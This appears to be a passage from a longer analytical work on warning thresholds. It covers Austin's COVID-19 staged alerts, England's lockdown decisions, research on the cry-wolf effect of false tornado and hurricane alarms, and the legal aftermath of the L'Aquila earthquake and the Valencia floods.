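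Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, worked out a rule for when the city should lock down and reopen. Lockdown would begin when the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions rose above a threshold. It would end when the average fell back below the threshold and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the beds available for them. To choose the threshold, they simulated the epidemic 300 times, with random variation in how the virus spread, and looked for the values that gave the fewest expected days of lockdown while keeping the chance of running out of beds at 1% or less.

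The best thresholds were 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that. The second could be higher because, in the simulations, enough people had caught the virus by then for the next wave to subside without a lockdown. The table compares this rule with the two extremes, up to September 2021.

| Policy | Expected days of lockdown | Expected deaths | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
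| Permanent lockdown | 555 | 81 | Within capacity |
| Lockdown at 80, later 215, admissions a day | 135 | 2,929 | Within capacity |
| No lockdown after 1 May | 38 | 2,957, plus deaths from lack of care | 80% over capacity |

A cautious official who picked 50 admissions a day as the lockdown threshold would also have protected the hospitals, but with more than 150 extra days of lockdown. Duque and colleagues state that their rule was not meant to minimise deaths, and the death toll they project under it is more than 30 times the toll under permanent lockdown.

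The thresholds also depended on the optimistic assumption that elderly and chronically ill people could cut their risk of infection by 95%. With a cut of 80%, the thresholds fell to 30 and 110, expected time in lockdown rose to 346 days, and deaths more than doubled.

### Four stages instead of two

A city that can only be open or locked down has to base a very expensive decision on a single number. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) added intermediate stages, named after colours. In the yellow stage the city limited indoor dining and banned large gatherings, in orange it closed indoor dining, and in red it told people to stay at home. Thresholds of 10, 20 and 120 hospital admissions a day separated the stages, and each stage had to last at least two weeks. The thresholds kept intensive care within its 331 beds in at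 least 95% of the simulations used to set them.

Austin's system uses a leading indicator as its trigger. The city changes stage when its patient count, which anyone can check, reaches a threshold set beforehand using forecasts from an epidemic model. Because the model is needed only to set the threshold, officials do not have to defend a new projection every time they tighten the rules.

The modellers chose hospital admissions because confirmed cases rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths came weeks too late. In *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022) found that admissions in Austin had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of intensive-care patients six days later. The best correlation for confirmed cases was 0.68.

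Yang and colleagues then tested their rule against four others in 300 new simulations. One of the four came from France's alert system and another from reopening criteria developed at Harvard.

| Condition for the strictest stage | Median days in that stage | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Over 120 admissions a day, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Over 90 admissions a day, two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
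| Over 200 admissions a day, four stages, set to protect hospital beds in general | 0 | 20% |
| COVID-19 patients in over 60% of intensive-care beds (France) | 39 | 38% |
| Over 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people (Harvard) | 42 | 0% |

The French condition comes closest to an observed trigger, because it waits for the beds to fill. In these simulations it produced more days of lockdown than Austin's rule and far more overflowing wards. By the time 60% of the beds are full, the patients who will need the rest have already caught the virus, and the city then needs a long lockdown to bring the numbers down. Without the orange stage, as in the two-stage rule, the city has to lock down sooner and for more than four times as long.

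The comparison is biased towards Austin's rule, because Yang and colleagues used the same model to design the rule and to test it. They also had to decide how burdensome each stage was, and counted a day in any stage as ten times as burdensome as a day in the stage below. A city that saw a smaller difference between orange and red would have chosen different thresholds.

### Austin's winter wave

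In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The modellers recalculated and found that the orange and red stages should start earlier. Fearing that an immediate announcement would undermine public trust, the city waited until admissions were rising again, but left time to explain the change before admissions reached the new thresholds. The delay may have been good public relations, but for a few weeks residents saw thresholds that the city's advisers had already replaced.

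The city entered its strictest stage, which the public knew as stage 5, on 23 December and left it on 9 February. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January, just below the limit of 200.

Austin's Stage 5 measures were advisory. FOX 7 Austin's *Officials discuss next steps as Austin elevated to Stage 5 restrictions* reports that officials described them as guidelines for individuals, which did not change the rules for businesses. The mayor and the county's chief official ordered restaurants to restrict indoor dining over the New Year, but the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on 1 January, according to The Texas Tribune (2021). Binding limits on restaurants took effect on 10 January, 18 days after the city's trigger was met. They came under a state rule that applied once COVID-19 patients had exceeded 15% of all hospital patients for seven days in a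 row.

It is hard to say how much the alert system achieved. By 22 March 2021, Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 120 in Houston's, 143 in Dallas's and 161 in Texas as a whole. Fewer infections explain only part of the gap. *Disproportionate impacts of COVID-19 in a large US city* estimates that about 24% of people in Austin's county had caught the virus by June 2021, compared with 32% of Texans. The county's infection rate was a quarter lower than the state's, but its death rate was less than half the state's, so its residents were probably also younger or healthier, or received better care. In the summer wave, the state closed bars on the day the city entered stage 5 and required masks a week later, so nobody can separate the effect of the city's alert from that of the state's orders.

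The forecasts on Austin's public dashboard tended to be too high at the peaks, and in both waves they showed that intensive care might run out of beds. They may have been too high partly because people saw them and stayed at home. A model that adjusts too slowly when an epidemic turns would also produce forecasts that are too high at the peaks.

### England's first lockdown

England's ministers had advice from SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, but no numerical threshold at which they had to act. England's first death from COVID-19 was on 5 March 2020. A week later the government told people with a fever or a persistent cough to self-isolate. On 16 March it asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it imposed a lockdown.

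The public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions in November 2025 and called the response "too little, too late". It described February 2020 as "a lost month", in which the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings (Social Care Today, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). The inquiry accepted that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary (Ireland, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, 2025).

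Most of the headlines were about one number from the Inquiry's summary, which said modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure came from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), in which Knock, Whittles and colleagues fitted a model to deaths, tests, hospital records and blood surveys, then reran it with the restrictions moved to different dates.

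| Timing of the first lockdown | Estimated deaths to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The earlier lockdown might have saved as few as 10,000 lives or as many as 33,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, told the Inquiry that the word "established" overstated the certainty of the result. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary agreed that the word was "too definitive". He noted that the full report had used more careful language, and said the finding on delay stood because it relied on all the evidence.

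The regulator's second point matters more for drawing lessons from the estimate. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller who gave the figure to the Inquiry, had confirmed to the regulator that the model brought forward the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the lockdown. The estimate is therefore for a scenario in which the government introduced voluntary measures on 9 March and a lockdown on 16 March.

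The growth rates that Arnold and colleagues measured show roughly how much the two changes differ. Moving every measure forward by a week would have avoided a week in which cases grew by a factor of 1.21 a day, which multiplies them by 3.8. Going straight to a lockdown on 16 March would have avoided a week of growth at the rate seen under the voluntary measures, only about 1.06 a day, which multiplies cases by 1.5. The second change would still have helped a lot, but much of the benefit in the 23,000 figure comes from asking people to stay apart sooner, before they were legally required to. Connah replied that the point did not change the Inquiry's position.

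Other critics rejected the whole approach. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had ignored research on whether lockdowns work, including a meta-analysis that estimated they reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3%. That figure is an average effect of lockdowns, whereas the 48% is Knock and colleagues' estimate for one country taking all its measures a week earlier, while cases were doubling every few days, so the two do not directly contradict each other.

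Arnold and colleagues, using a much simpler method, estimated 34,000 fewer deaths, and they cite two other models that gave 28,000 and 30,000. This agreement doesn't resolve the critics' reasonable doubts about causes, because such estimates attribute the slowdown to the restrictions that came before it and assume that the same measures would have worked as well a week earlier. People may have been staying at home partly out of fear, and they had less reason for fear on 9 March. Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had brought forward its autumn measures too. Their count stops on 1 July, so it would miss deaths that an earlier lockdown only postponed.

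The delay still looks unwise. Infections kept doubling while the lockdown was delayed, and although the exact number of deaths is uncertain, all of these estimates are in the thousands.

### The chart of October 2020

Infections rose again that autumn, and on 14 September the government limited gatherings to six people. Later that month SAGE proposed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, but ministers rejected it and, from 14 October, put each area into one of three tiers of restrictions. The tiers resembled Austin's stages, but no published threshold determined when an area moved up. Knock and colleagues estimate that these measures slowed the virus without stopping its growth. The Inquiry later concluded that indecision that autumn had allowed the virus to spread and led to another lockdown, according to the BBC (2025).

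On 31 October Johnson announced that lockdown, and his advisers showed a chart of how many people might die over the winter if nothing changed. One curve, which peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day, was several weeks old, and its modellers had already produced lower figures. Critics pointed out that it implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November, when the true number was below 300. A few days later the government corrected a separate six-week projection, lowering the top of its range from 1,500 deaths a day to 1,000. The UK Statistics Authority criticised the government for using such figures without publishing the data and assumptions behind them.

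There was a case for a lockdown without that curve, because infections were growing under the existing rules and hospitals would eventually fill if that continued. Showing the most alarming line let opponents argue about the chart instead. Deaths did pass 1,000 a day in January, but this doesn't show that the curve was right, because a more transmissible variant had spread by then and the October curve had not allowed for it.

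### The Omicron decision

Just over a year later, the government faced a decision that depended more heavily on a forecast, because hospital admissions from Omicron, a new variant, had not yet risen. *Ninety-eighth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021), the minutes for 7 December, records rapid growth in Omicron infections and SAGE's expectation that admissions would follow. SAGE told ministers that they would need to consider further measures urgently if they wanted to reduce the risk to hospitals.

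A week later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021), from the government's committee of epidemic modellers, put the doubling time at around two days. At that rate, with the 12-day delay from the first example, infections would grow 64-fold before the first patients reached hospital. No epidemic can grow that fast for long, because it runs out of people to infect, but such fast growth left very little time to wait for better data.

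How ill Omicron made people was still unknown. SPI-M-O reported estimates that the risk of hospital admission was 15% to 80% lower than with Delta, the previous variant, but had little confidence in any of them. For the same number of infections, a 20% reduction would mean four times as many patients as an 80% reduction. While infections are doubling every two days, the larger reduction would delay the same number of admissions by only four days, so even a mild variant could soon have filled the wards. Once the wave peaks, however, the fourfold difference may determine whether hospitals cope.

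Advisers warned that stricter measures would be much less effective if ministers delayed them until 2022. Ministers declined a lockdown but kept the milder "Plan B" rules, which included masks and working from home, and sped up booster vaccinations while they waited for evidence on severity. They made part of the decision immediately and deferred the rest, which American officials had refused to do in 1976. Admissions then stayed below many of the modelled scenarios. Michael Simmons, writing in the *Spectator*, a magazine critical of the restrictions, compared admissions with University of Warwick scenarios and found that the closest match was the one in which Omicron was only 10% as severe as Delta.

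This doesn't mean Omicron was that mild. Simmons himself noted that nobody had claimed it was, and such a low severity is outside the range SPI-M-O gave. More likely, several assumptions were too pessimistic at once. For example, people may have met others less before Christmas, or immunity may have held up better than expected.

Because ministers did not lock down, outsiders could compare the projections with what happened under roughly the policy assumed in some of them. If ministers had locked down, the same low admissions would have looked like proof that the lockdown had worked. The good outcome does not show whether the gamble was sensible, because ministers made it before anyone knew how severe the variant was.

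### Scenarios and forecasts

The modellers replied that they had not made forecasts. A **scenario** describes what would follow from its assumptions, for example that Omicron is half as severe as Delta and people keep mixing as they do now. It has not failed if those assumptions prove false. A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, so it can be scored afterwards. SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2021) stated that its curves "are not forecasts or predictions". The curves extended the trends in data up to 6 December and could not account for Omicron's rapid growth.

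In practice, the public did not see the distinction. A chart of deaths shown at a press conference to explain a lockdown looks like a forecast, even with a disclaimer in small print. The modellers lost credibility when deaths or admissions turned out lower, because critics counted the difference as an error in a prediction the modellers had never claimed to make, and took their explanation for an excuse.

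They were not blameless, though, because a minister can't apply the cost-loss rule to scenarios, which have no probabilities. The Warwick team modelled Omicron at 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of Delta's severity, according to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021). A minister who weighted the four equally would have put a 25% chance on Omicron being as severe as Delta, a severity above SPI-M-O's range of estimates. Likewise, full hospitals in three of the four scenarios would not have implied a 75% chance of full hospitals, because the modellers chose which severities to run.

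An article in The Spectator Australia defends the modellers, arguing that it was impossible to tell which scenarios were more likely and that the teams gave the government the full range, from a wave smaller than the previous winter's to one many times larger. This is honest, but it leaves ministers to judge how likely each scenario is, and they know less about epidemics than the modellers do. The swine flu advisers of 1976 withheld their probabilities for much the same reason. Readers of the Bank of England's 2026 energy scenarios could get a rough probability from options prices. Epidemics have no such market, so the modellers would have had to give their own rough odds and accept being scored on them.

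A trigger based on admissions avoids some of this difficulty, because it needs no separate estimate of severity. If a variant is mild, fewer people go to hospital, and the city reaches the threshold later or not at all. Austin passed its stage 5 threshold, by then 50 admissions a day, on 31 December 2021, according to ATXtoday. But the faster a variant spreads, the less warning such a trigger gives. In Austin's first year, admissions ran about six days ahead of intensive care. If infections double every two days, they rise eightfold in six days, so a threshold that was safe in 2020 could be far too high for Omicron. By then the city was also watching the transmission rate and the share of positive tests, both of which change before admissions do.

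## Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

Under the cost-loss rule, a forecaster should accept many false alarms when protection costs little and the danger is great. The rule assumes that people will respond to the tenth alarm as they did to the first. But false alarms may make people respond less to later warnings, which is called the **cry-wolf effect**. If so, each false alarm also reduces the protection that later warnings provide.

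Most of the research is on tornadoes in the United States, where the National Weather Service issues frequent warnings and about three-quarters of them are false alarms. After a warning, a household has only minutes to reach shelter.

### Tornado deaths and injuries

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. After they controlled for differences such as tornado strength, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. The result held for several ways of drawing the areas and choosing the years.

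Casualty figures don't rely on people to remember what they did or predict what they would do, but they also don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that the analysis missed. For example, if hills make storms harder to read on radar, forecasters there may raise more false alarms, and residents may not see a tornado until it is closer.

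Around 2012 forecasters began issuing shorter warnings and putting more weight on avoiding false alarms. They also caught fewer tornadoes and gave less notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes Simmons as seeing merit in reducing false alarms despite these risks. But in their own paper, he and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, and concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading more misses for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

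### What people believe and what they do

People seem not to notice how often tornado warnings are false, though one would expect them to if false alarms cause complacency. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornado events or warnings. Asked how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2. In most of those areas, more than half of the warnings had been false. After allowing for other factors, Trainor and colleagues found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict what its residents believed.

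The county's false-alarm ratio did predict whether residents had taken protective action. For each extra 10 percentage points on the ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any such action were about 18% lower. If 50% of people would otherwise act, that would reduce the share to 45%. The effect on taking shelter was larger. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, partly because only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part and partly because they cannot explain how a ratio that people misjudge affects their behaviour. People may stop reacting without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way.

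*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link in a larger sample of 4,049 online survey responses from 12 south-eastern states. Participants estimated the false alarm ratio in their area at 39% on average, but it was about 87%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether participants had acted on a past warning. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also remember the false alarms.

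Lim and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. The average participant's county had about 13 tornado warnings in the five years they counted, so a single extra tornado would have changed its false-alarm ratio by about eight percentage points. That much random variation would make a real link between false alarms and behaviour look weaker than it is.

By contrast, the survey study *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed events to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. According to Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022), its respondents in places with more false alarms did perceive more of them, which neither of the other surveys found. A forecaster who warns less often to protect her reputation may still lose trust by missing more events.

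### Repeated evacuations

A tornado warning may send a family to the basement for half an hour, while a hurricane evacuation can take days and cost hundreds of dollars, so one might expect people to resent an unnecessary evacuation more. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents of two resort towns within two weeks of the second storm.

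Evacuation rose from 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran, and three-quarters of people made the same choice both times. If these percentages all describe the same people, about 21% evacuated only for Fran and about 3% only for Bertha, so very few behaved as the cry-wolf effect predicts. However, Fran was the stronger storm, and the extra danger could have hidden some loss of confidence in the warnings.

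When asked whether they would leave for the next hurricane, a third of respondents said yes, 21% said no, and most of the rest said it depended on the storm. Only a few of those who said no gave earlier false alarms as a reason. Most of them thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had not left for either storm. This offers some reassurance that people who evacuated needlessly before storms such as Hurricane Rita would heed the next warning, though nobody in South Carolina had spent a day stuck on a hot highway, as many did in Texas.

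Dow did find that residents paid little attention to officials. When asked for their most reliable source, more than twice as many named the Weather Channel as the governor's office. She describes this as a significant loss of credibility, but without a survey from before the two storms, it is hard to tell whether the false alarms caused it.

People surveyed after unneeded earthquake alerts in Japan, New Zealand and the United States have generally tolerated them, as did the Nevada seismologist who preferred a needless alert to a missed one. But people who are glad to get alerts may still not take cover when the next one comes. In December 2025, ShakeAlert issued its first alert for an earthquake that had not happened, so there has been little chance to see how Americans respond to warnings after a false one.

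### An experiment with icy roads

A laboratory experiment can vary the false alarms and keep everything else the same. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which students decided whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 a night and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so under the cost-loss rule students should have salted when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. A computer advised most of the students on each of 60 nights, and LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before it recommended salting. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of a freeze. He analysed the results of 354 people.

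| Computer advises salt at | Share of advice that was false | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs are what each student's choices would lead to on average, regardless of the actual weather. Students who received the most false alarms did worst, and those given advice but no probability did no better than a group that had only a temperature forecast. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change costs, trust or compliance. Compliance fell at 40%, although false alarms were at their lowest. At that threshold the advice was often not to salt when students should have, so it was sensible to ignore it.

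Showing students the probability helped more. At the 20% threshold, it saved $59 a night, nearly half the gap between what students spent and the $920 they would have spent by always following the advice. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more often.

The experiment shows that false alarms can cause people to disregard advice, which the surveys cannot show. But its false alarm ratio varied only between 53% and 68%, well below the ratio for tornado warnings in the south-east, and the participants' lives were not at risk.

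### Why the findings conflict

These researchers measured different things, and a false alarm can affect one without affecting another.

| Study | Outcome | Weaker response with more false alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | Yes, by inference |
| Trainor and colleagues | Action after a recent warning | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues | Action after a past warning | No |
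| Ripberger and colleagues | Trust and stated intentions | Yes |
| Dow | Evacuation for two hurricanes | Little sign of it |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Choices in a game | Yes at the highest rate |

Trust is an especially poor guide to behaviour. In LeClerc's experiment, trust tended to rise as false alarms fell, even when the advice had become too lax to be useful. In South Carolina, people had little regard for official advice, but more of them evacuated for the second storm than for the first.

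People also define false alarms differently from the Weather Service. Officially, a tornado warning is false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, and 35% described a warning that someone had issued without good cause, in some cases by lying. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm for tornadoes. If a tornado just misses the warned area and destroys a farm, the Weather Service records a false alarm, but the people it warned probably think they had a narrow escape.

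That distinction may explain much of the calm reaction to the Dutch evacuation of 200,000 people in 1995. Residents had seen the Rhine and the Meuse high against the dykes, and the government responded by speeding up work to strengthen them. The case is weaker evidence on whether people would leave again, because no evacuation of that size has followed.

The 1998 drought forecast for southern Africa, by contrast, led to a public backlash. One possible explanation is that rain was adequate that season, so farmers saw no sign that the danger had been real, whereas the Dutch had seen the flood close to their homes. Another is that the precaution itself did harm, as the swine flu vaccine did in 1976. Farmers who had planted less lost part of a harvest, while the Dutch returned to dry houses. Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations, and the backlash shows that people were angry,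 not that they ignored the next forecast.

Even if the cry-wolf effect is real, it has to be large to justify warning less often. In Stephenson's example of freezing days, a looser threshold raises the hit rate from 47% to 75% and the false alarm ratio from about 83% to 90%. This protects more people unless their response falls by more than a third. If the link that Trainor and colleagues found is causal and applies here, seven extra points on the false alarm ratio would cut the share who act from 50% to between 46% and 47%. This comparison leaves out the burden of responding and applies a tornado figure to frost warnings. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures suggest a much less favourable trade-off. Still, a forecaster who warns less often for fear of crying wolf will miss more events, and the loss of attention she hopes to avoid is uncertain.

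### Remedies

Stating the probability is the best-supported approach. Besides the road-salting experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar game in which probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to take precautions, because a flat recommendation implies a certainty that the next false alarm disproves. Giving both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefit of each. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people who saw probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more than those who saw only an outline of the warned area. Adding colours to the map caused several misunderstandings.

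Probabilities can also make people too relaxed about unlikely disasters. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, salting was worthwhile above a 17% chance of frost. When the chance was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability chose to salt less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because one in five sounded too low to act on. LeClerc suggests also telling people how many times more likely than usual the event is, as Japan's earthquake advisory did in 2024. He warns that in medicine such comparisons can make people overcautious, which would fit the closed beaches and cancelled holidays that followed the Japanese advisory.

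Smaller warning areas reduce the time people lose to each false alarm, whether or not they make anyone more attentive to the next warning. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at a cost of $2.7 billion. A warning drawn around the storm's likely path spares people elsewhere in the county.

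The case for promptly explaining false alarms rests mostly on common sense. LeClerc cites research on car warning systems in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could tell what had caused them. But explaining beforehand how a system reaches its advice made little difference in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* or in his experiments. Trainor and colleagues point out that the Weather Service had no procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. Since a third of their respondents thought of false alarms as warnings issued without good cause, an explanation might at least correct that belief.

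Graded alerts are common but have less evidence behind them. According to Bentley (2021), every American tornado warning since March 2016 has carried a label showing whether someone has observed the tornado or only radar has indicated it, and forecasters also estimate its likely impact. Grading lets an agency keep its most urgent language for the worst cases, but nationwide use doesn't show that people respond better to graded warnings.

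## Who is held responsible when a warning is wrong or late

The people who issue warnings also have something to lose from errors. Suppose an official expects a personal penalty of *f* for a false alarm and *m* for a miss. If the chance of the event is *p*, warning costs her (1 − *p*) × *f* on average, and staying quiet costs her *p* × *m*. She is safer warning when

*p* > *f*/(*f* + *m*).

If a miss would hurt an official nine times as much as a false alarm, she warns when the chance of disaster reaches 10%, which is also the right threshold under the cost-loss rule when acting costs a tenth of the loss. If a miss could send her to prison and a false alarm would only embarrass her, the ratio might be 99 to 1, and she warns at 1%. If she would answer for a false alarm but nobody would answer for a miss, as with aid to Somalia in 2011, she never warns. Courts have had to consider prison sentences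 in Italy for a reassurance and in Spain for a late alert.

### L'Aquila

Small earthquakes began around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in October 2008, and more than 100 struck in March 2009. *Reflections on the L’Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* describes how an amateur seismologist added to the alarm by claiming that radon gas could reveal an imminent earthquake. On 31 March the national Major Risks Commission met in the city to tell residents what scientists knew. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

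Italy then tried six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, an official of the national Civil Protection Department, for manslaughter and injury through negligence. Prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione*, the trial court's written reasons, reproduces the charge. Many accounts wrongly claim that the scientists were tried for failing to predict the earthquake. Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, calls the trial one of the most misunderstood events in disaster science.

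Some of the statements in the charge were cautious, such as that a strong earthquake like that of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out. The charge also included the statement that there was no danger, and that the situation was even favourable because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. That reasoning was wrong, because it would take roughly 2,000 tremors of magnitude 4.1, like the one the day before the meeting, to release the energy of one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. According to Science Chronicle (2016), the reassurance came from De Bernardinis and did not match the scientists' more careful assessment, but the charge held all seven responsible for it. It named 37 of the dead and alleged that the defendants' conduct alone had led them to stay indoors.

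In October 2012, after 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake (*Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial*, Physics Today, 2013). He faulted the defendants for ignoring relevant studies and giving advice that was "vague, generic and ineffective" (quoted in Research Professional News, 2013). He also found that they had uncritically gone along with a "media operation" to calm the public. According to Physics World, the head of Civil Protection had ordered the operation.

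Billi's reasoning depended on a local habit of going outside when the ground shook. The cost-loss rule supports that habit even if the danger is very small, because a few uncomfortable hours outdoors are a minor loss compared with a death. Residents therefore had reason to change what they did if they heard that there was no danger, but not if they heard only that a large earthquake was unlikely.

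To convict, the court also had to find that the reassurance had caused particular deaths. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* describes this as the crucial step, since the prosecution had to prove that people who would otherwise have left town or slept in their cars stayed at home because of what they had heard. On this question, according to Crispi (2018) in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, the trial court used a theory about how communities form shared beliefs, while the appeal court relied on common experience.

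In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It cleared him over 16 deaths and upheld his conviction over 13 (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015)).

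The prosecutor complained that the appeal ruling put all the blame on De Bernardinis and Civil Protection. There is a good case for blaming only them, because the scientists had not ruled out a large earthquake and several of them disowned the reassuring messages. But experts who meet to inform the public may still have a duty to correct an official who misinforms it.

### Valencia

On 29 October 2024, floods killed 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather agency, AEMET, had a red warning in force from early morning. The regional government, which was responsible for the emergency response, sent an alert to mobile phones more than twelve and a half hours later.

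| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 | AEMET's red warning is in force |
| Midday | Carlos Mazón, the regional president, says the storm should ease at about 18:00 |
| 15:00 | Mazón begins a restaurant lunch that lasts until shortly before 19:47 |
| 19:00 | Officials are still discussing the text of the alert, and water is flooding the town of Paiporta |
| 20:11 | The alert reaches phones |

The forecast was good enough to act on, but nothing required anyone to issue an alert. *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) reports a senior emergency official's testimony that the delay came from debating whether to tell people to stay indoors and from replacing words that seemed too Catalan. Officials could have settled both questions months earlier by approving a standard message. An alert sent at 7:36 could not have told people which streets would flood, so they would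 probably have needed a second one as the water rose.

Much of the investigation concerns who was in charge of the alert. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for emergencies, said at first that she had learned of the phone system only that day and that technicians were responsible for its messages. But in a recording from 19:00, she gives instructions about the wording. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026) also reports that a senior colleague told the judge the department had known about the system for a long time.

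Twenty-one courts opened inquiries, and in early 2025 one judge in the town of Catarroja took over the combined case. She is treating the 230 deaths as reckless homicides, according to *La jueza de la dana de Valencia pide al TSJCV que investigue* (Ballester, 2026). The formal suspects are Pradas, whom Mazón dismissed after the floods, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. Mazón resigned as president in November 2025 but kept his seat in the regional parliament, so only the region's high court can investigate him.

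In February 2026 the judge sent that court a 109-page request to do so. According to Orain's *La jueza de la DANA pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia Valenciano* (2026), she accused Mazón of "negligent inactivity" and wrote that a great many of the deaths had the lack of warnings in common. On the second anniversary of the floods he was still a deputy, and Marco's *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (2026) described him as a sort of "potential suspect".

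The judge has extended her investigation to April 2027 (Barrionuevo (2026), *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA*). In October 2026 she wrote that people in the district of La Torre might have lived if Pradas and Argüeso had done their jobs, and that an alert telling residents to go upstairs could have saved lives (Barrionuevo (2026), *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*). On 12 November Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*, reported that she was also investigating a failed meeting about the risk at the Forata dam. She declined to open speculative inquiries into local mayors because they had no legal duty to protect people in this emergency. Nobody has stood trial yet, and any prosecutor will find it hard, as in L'Aquila, to show that an earlier alert would have saved particular people.

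### What each form of accountability encourages

Criminal law is the harshest way to hold someone responsible for a warning. Institutions elsewhere use milder methods, which affect later warnings differently.

| Form | What sets it off | Likely effect on warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation to parliament | An error in either direction | Little push either way |
| Independent review | Usually a disaster or a public dispute | Better rules, years later |
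| Criminal liability | Deaths | Over-warning by officials, silence from advisers |
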